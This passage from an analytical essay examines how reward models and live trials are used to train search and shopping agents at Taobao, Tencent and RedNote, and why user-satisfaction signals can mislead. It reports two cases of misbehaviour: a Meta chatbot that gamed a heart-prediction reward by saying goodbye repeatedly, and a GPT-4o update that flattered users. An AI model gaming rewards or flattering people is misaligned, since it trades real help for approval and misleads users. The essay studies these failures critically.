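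Labels from shoppers' behavior are cheap to collect, and some record choices that shoppers spent money on. But a purchase only shows what someone chose from the products the app displayed, and they may have regretted it later.

The reward model, E-GenRM, writes weighted criteria for each decision, scores both responses on them and adds up the scores. It first learned to imitate evaluations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the right response and for making factual claims that the available evidence supported, with the second reward given a weight of 0.25. The last stage added pairs in which both options met the shopper's stated requirements and the choice depended only on personal taste.

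One version of the judge can also search product information and reviews before it judges. In training, it gained a point for a necessary search followed by the right choice, and lost a point for searching unnecessarily or failing to search when needed. This cut the share of judgements in which it searched from 96% to 22%, with no loss of overall accuracy. A similar judge for research reports could open the linked pages.

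On 373 decisions labelled by experts, E-GenRM chose the right response 82.6% of the time without search and 87.4% with search, a difference of 18 decisions. The experts had seen what the shopper did next, so their labels were not independent of the behaviour that supplied the training labels. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same preference pairs scored 66.2%, but E-GenRM had also learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluations, so the gap doesn't show that written criteria are better than a single number. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 80.4% with one fixed rubric for every decision, whereas a fixed rubric scored near chance on Lv and colleagues' close pairs of reports. A fixed rubric probably catches deliberate faults more easily.

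Sun and colleagues then used E-GenRM to train a shopping agent and tested it on Taobao for 14 days. Satisfaction rose by 2.33 percentage points (p = 0.008) and "effective assistance" by 1.39 points (p = 0.043), but the paper doesn't define either measure. The agent also displayed product cards more often, and its slowest responses became 18% faster. Either change could have made shoppers more satisfied even if the recommendations were no better.

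The trial also can't show how much of the gain depended on E-GenRM, because the researchers report no live results for an agent trained with another judge. In offline tests with GRPO, a prompted Gemini judge calibrated by experts raised the agent's overall score from 0.653 to 0.715, and E-GenRM raised it to 0.728. The Gemini judge therefore produced about four-fifths of E-GenRM's offline gain.

### Training the search stages at Yuanbao

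Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, used rubrics to train the stages of Tencent's Yuanbao Search that supply documents to the answering model. The first stage retrieves about 1,000 documents, the second ranks them and keeps about 20, and the third selects three to eight.

To write a rubric for a query, the system has three language models each search the web and answer the query. It extracts criteria from their answers, then merges the criteria and makes them more specific using the top 15 documents from the live search engine. Some criteria describe information the documents should contain, and others describe faults that lose points.

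A large model then grades individual documents from 0 to 3 against the rubric. A smaller model learns to reproduce these grades and labels millions of documents. The developers use these labeled documents to train retrieval and ranking. The selection stage needs a different reward because two good documents may contain the same information. A judge therefore scores the whole selected set, and training combines GRPO with imitation of the best set in each group.

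The judge scores only the documents, so the answering model can't raise this reward by writing confidently. The selection stage could still learn to leave out contrary evidence, such as a transit agency's losses, if the rubric didn't require it.

The judge agreed with people on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs of document sets when it used the full rubric, and on 68.7% when it used no rubric. Removing the criteria for faults lowered agreement to 72.8%, a much larger drop than giving all criteria equal weight, which lowered it to 79.0%.

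The live trial ran for 14 days on 5% of traffic. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 queries from it and had annotators compare the old and new systems' answers without knowing which was which. Their measure is

$$\frac{\text{better} - \text{worse}}{\text{better} + \text{same} + \text{worse}}$$

The full system scored 8.52%, which is the percentage of queries where the new answer was better minus the percentage where it was worse. For example, it would get this score if the new answer was better on 30% of queries, worse on about 21.5% and equally good on the rest. If there was one judgement per query and half were ties, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 13%.

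When tested separately, selection scored 4.82%, ranking 3.94% and retrieval 0.40%. Lu and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, but the retrieval result is doubtful unless the annotators made many more than 1,000 judgements. With 1,000 judgements, 0.40% is a net lead of four answers, which could be significant only if nearly all the other comparisons were ties. Lu and colleagues also call the 8.52% the improvement that users experienced, but the judgements came from annotators who had not asked the questions themselves.

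### What live trials add

Live queries contain problems that test writers may not think of, and, as in Search Arena, the users know what they wanted. In January 2026, a RedNote user asked when they could listen to a certain song for free. The old model recommended a radio premiere from the previous August, while SearchLLM identified that event as over and listed places to hear the song now.

A live trial can also test whether a reward model predicts people's reactions to a model trained on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with a chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a message with a heart, which happened for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. They then trained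 new versions with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Hearts increased in the trial, as the reward model had predicted, but a separate reward model trained on annotators' preferences scored the responses lower for helpfulness. Han and colleagues also found that the heart model distinguished poorly between factual and false responses. This is a clear live case of reward hacking with a reward model trained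 on human feedback, although the chatbot was not a search agent and the labels were single reactions rather than preference pairs.

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) randomly assigned people to do shopping searches with either ordinary search or a tool based on a language model. On a task where the model often made mistakes, an estimated 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the language model. Users still strongly preferred the language model. No one who saw a wrong answer searched again for the same product and feature, so treating a low rate of repeat searches as a sign of success would have missed these errors.

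A user who can't tell that an answer is wrong has no reason to search again. RedNote's fall in repeat searches could therefore mean that more people got what they needed, or that more people believed wrong answers. The daily audit makes the first explanation more likely, though the audit would be more convincing with figures for both models.

Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, had trained judges at Microsoft watch recordings of search sessions. In a sample weighted towards difficult sessions, 53.2% of the queries that ended without a click had succeeded, and 6.5% of those with a click had failed. Time on a page is just as ambiguous, because a long stay can mean that someone is reading a useful answer or struggling to find one. The researchers combined time, scrolling and reworded queries into a better measure, but their judges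 also inferred success from what users did, so a user who read a false answer and left satisfied could still count as a success.

Asking users directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions gave an objective assistant an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for an ordinary one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than when they argued for false ones.

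In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations and penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list. In Search Arena, by contrast, answers with more citations tended to get more votes. Readers can see such a mismatch without opening a link, so the result doesn't show that they would notice when a cited brochure fails to support a claim.

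OpenAI released a model after misreading this kind of evidence. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o trained partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, and the company launched it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the launch. OpenAI believes that the user ratings helped weaken the main reward, which had limited flattery.

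### Short trials and company reports

Two weeks may also be too short for users to discover that an answer was wrong. The council might only learn what its buses can do in hard frost after buying them. Effects on behaviour can also take time to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an experiment in which Facebook sent users only the most relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. But in *WeSearch* (2026), a test of WeChat's search engine, small early gains in clicks and time on the results page lasted for a month.

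The companies also chose which trials and measures to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to the companies' traffic. A company could make the results more informative by checking claims from both groups against the linked pages. If 11% of the old model's claims lacked support, detecting a rise to 13% would usually take about 4,100 claims from each group, assuming errors in the same answer were independent. Checking them all at a minute per claim would take about 140 hours.
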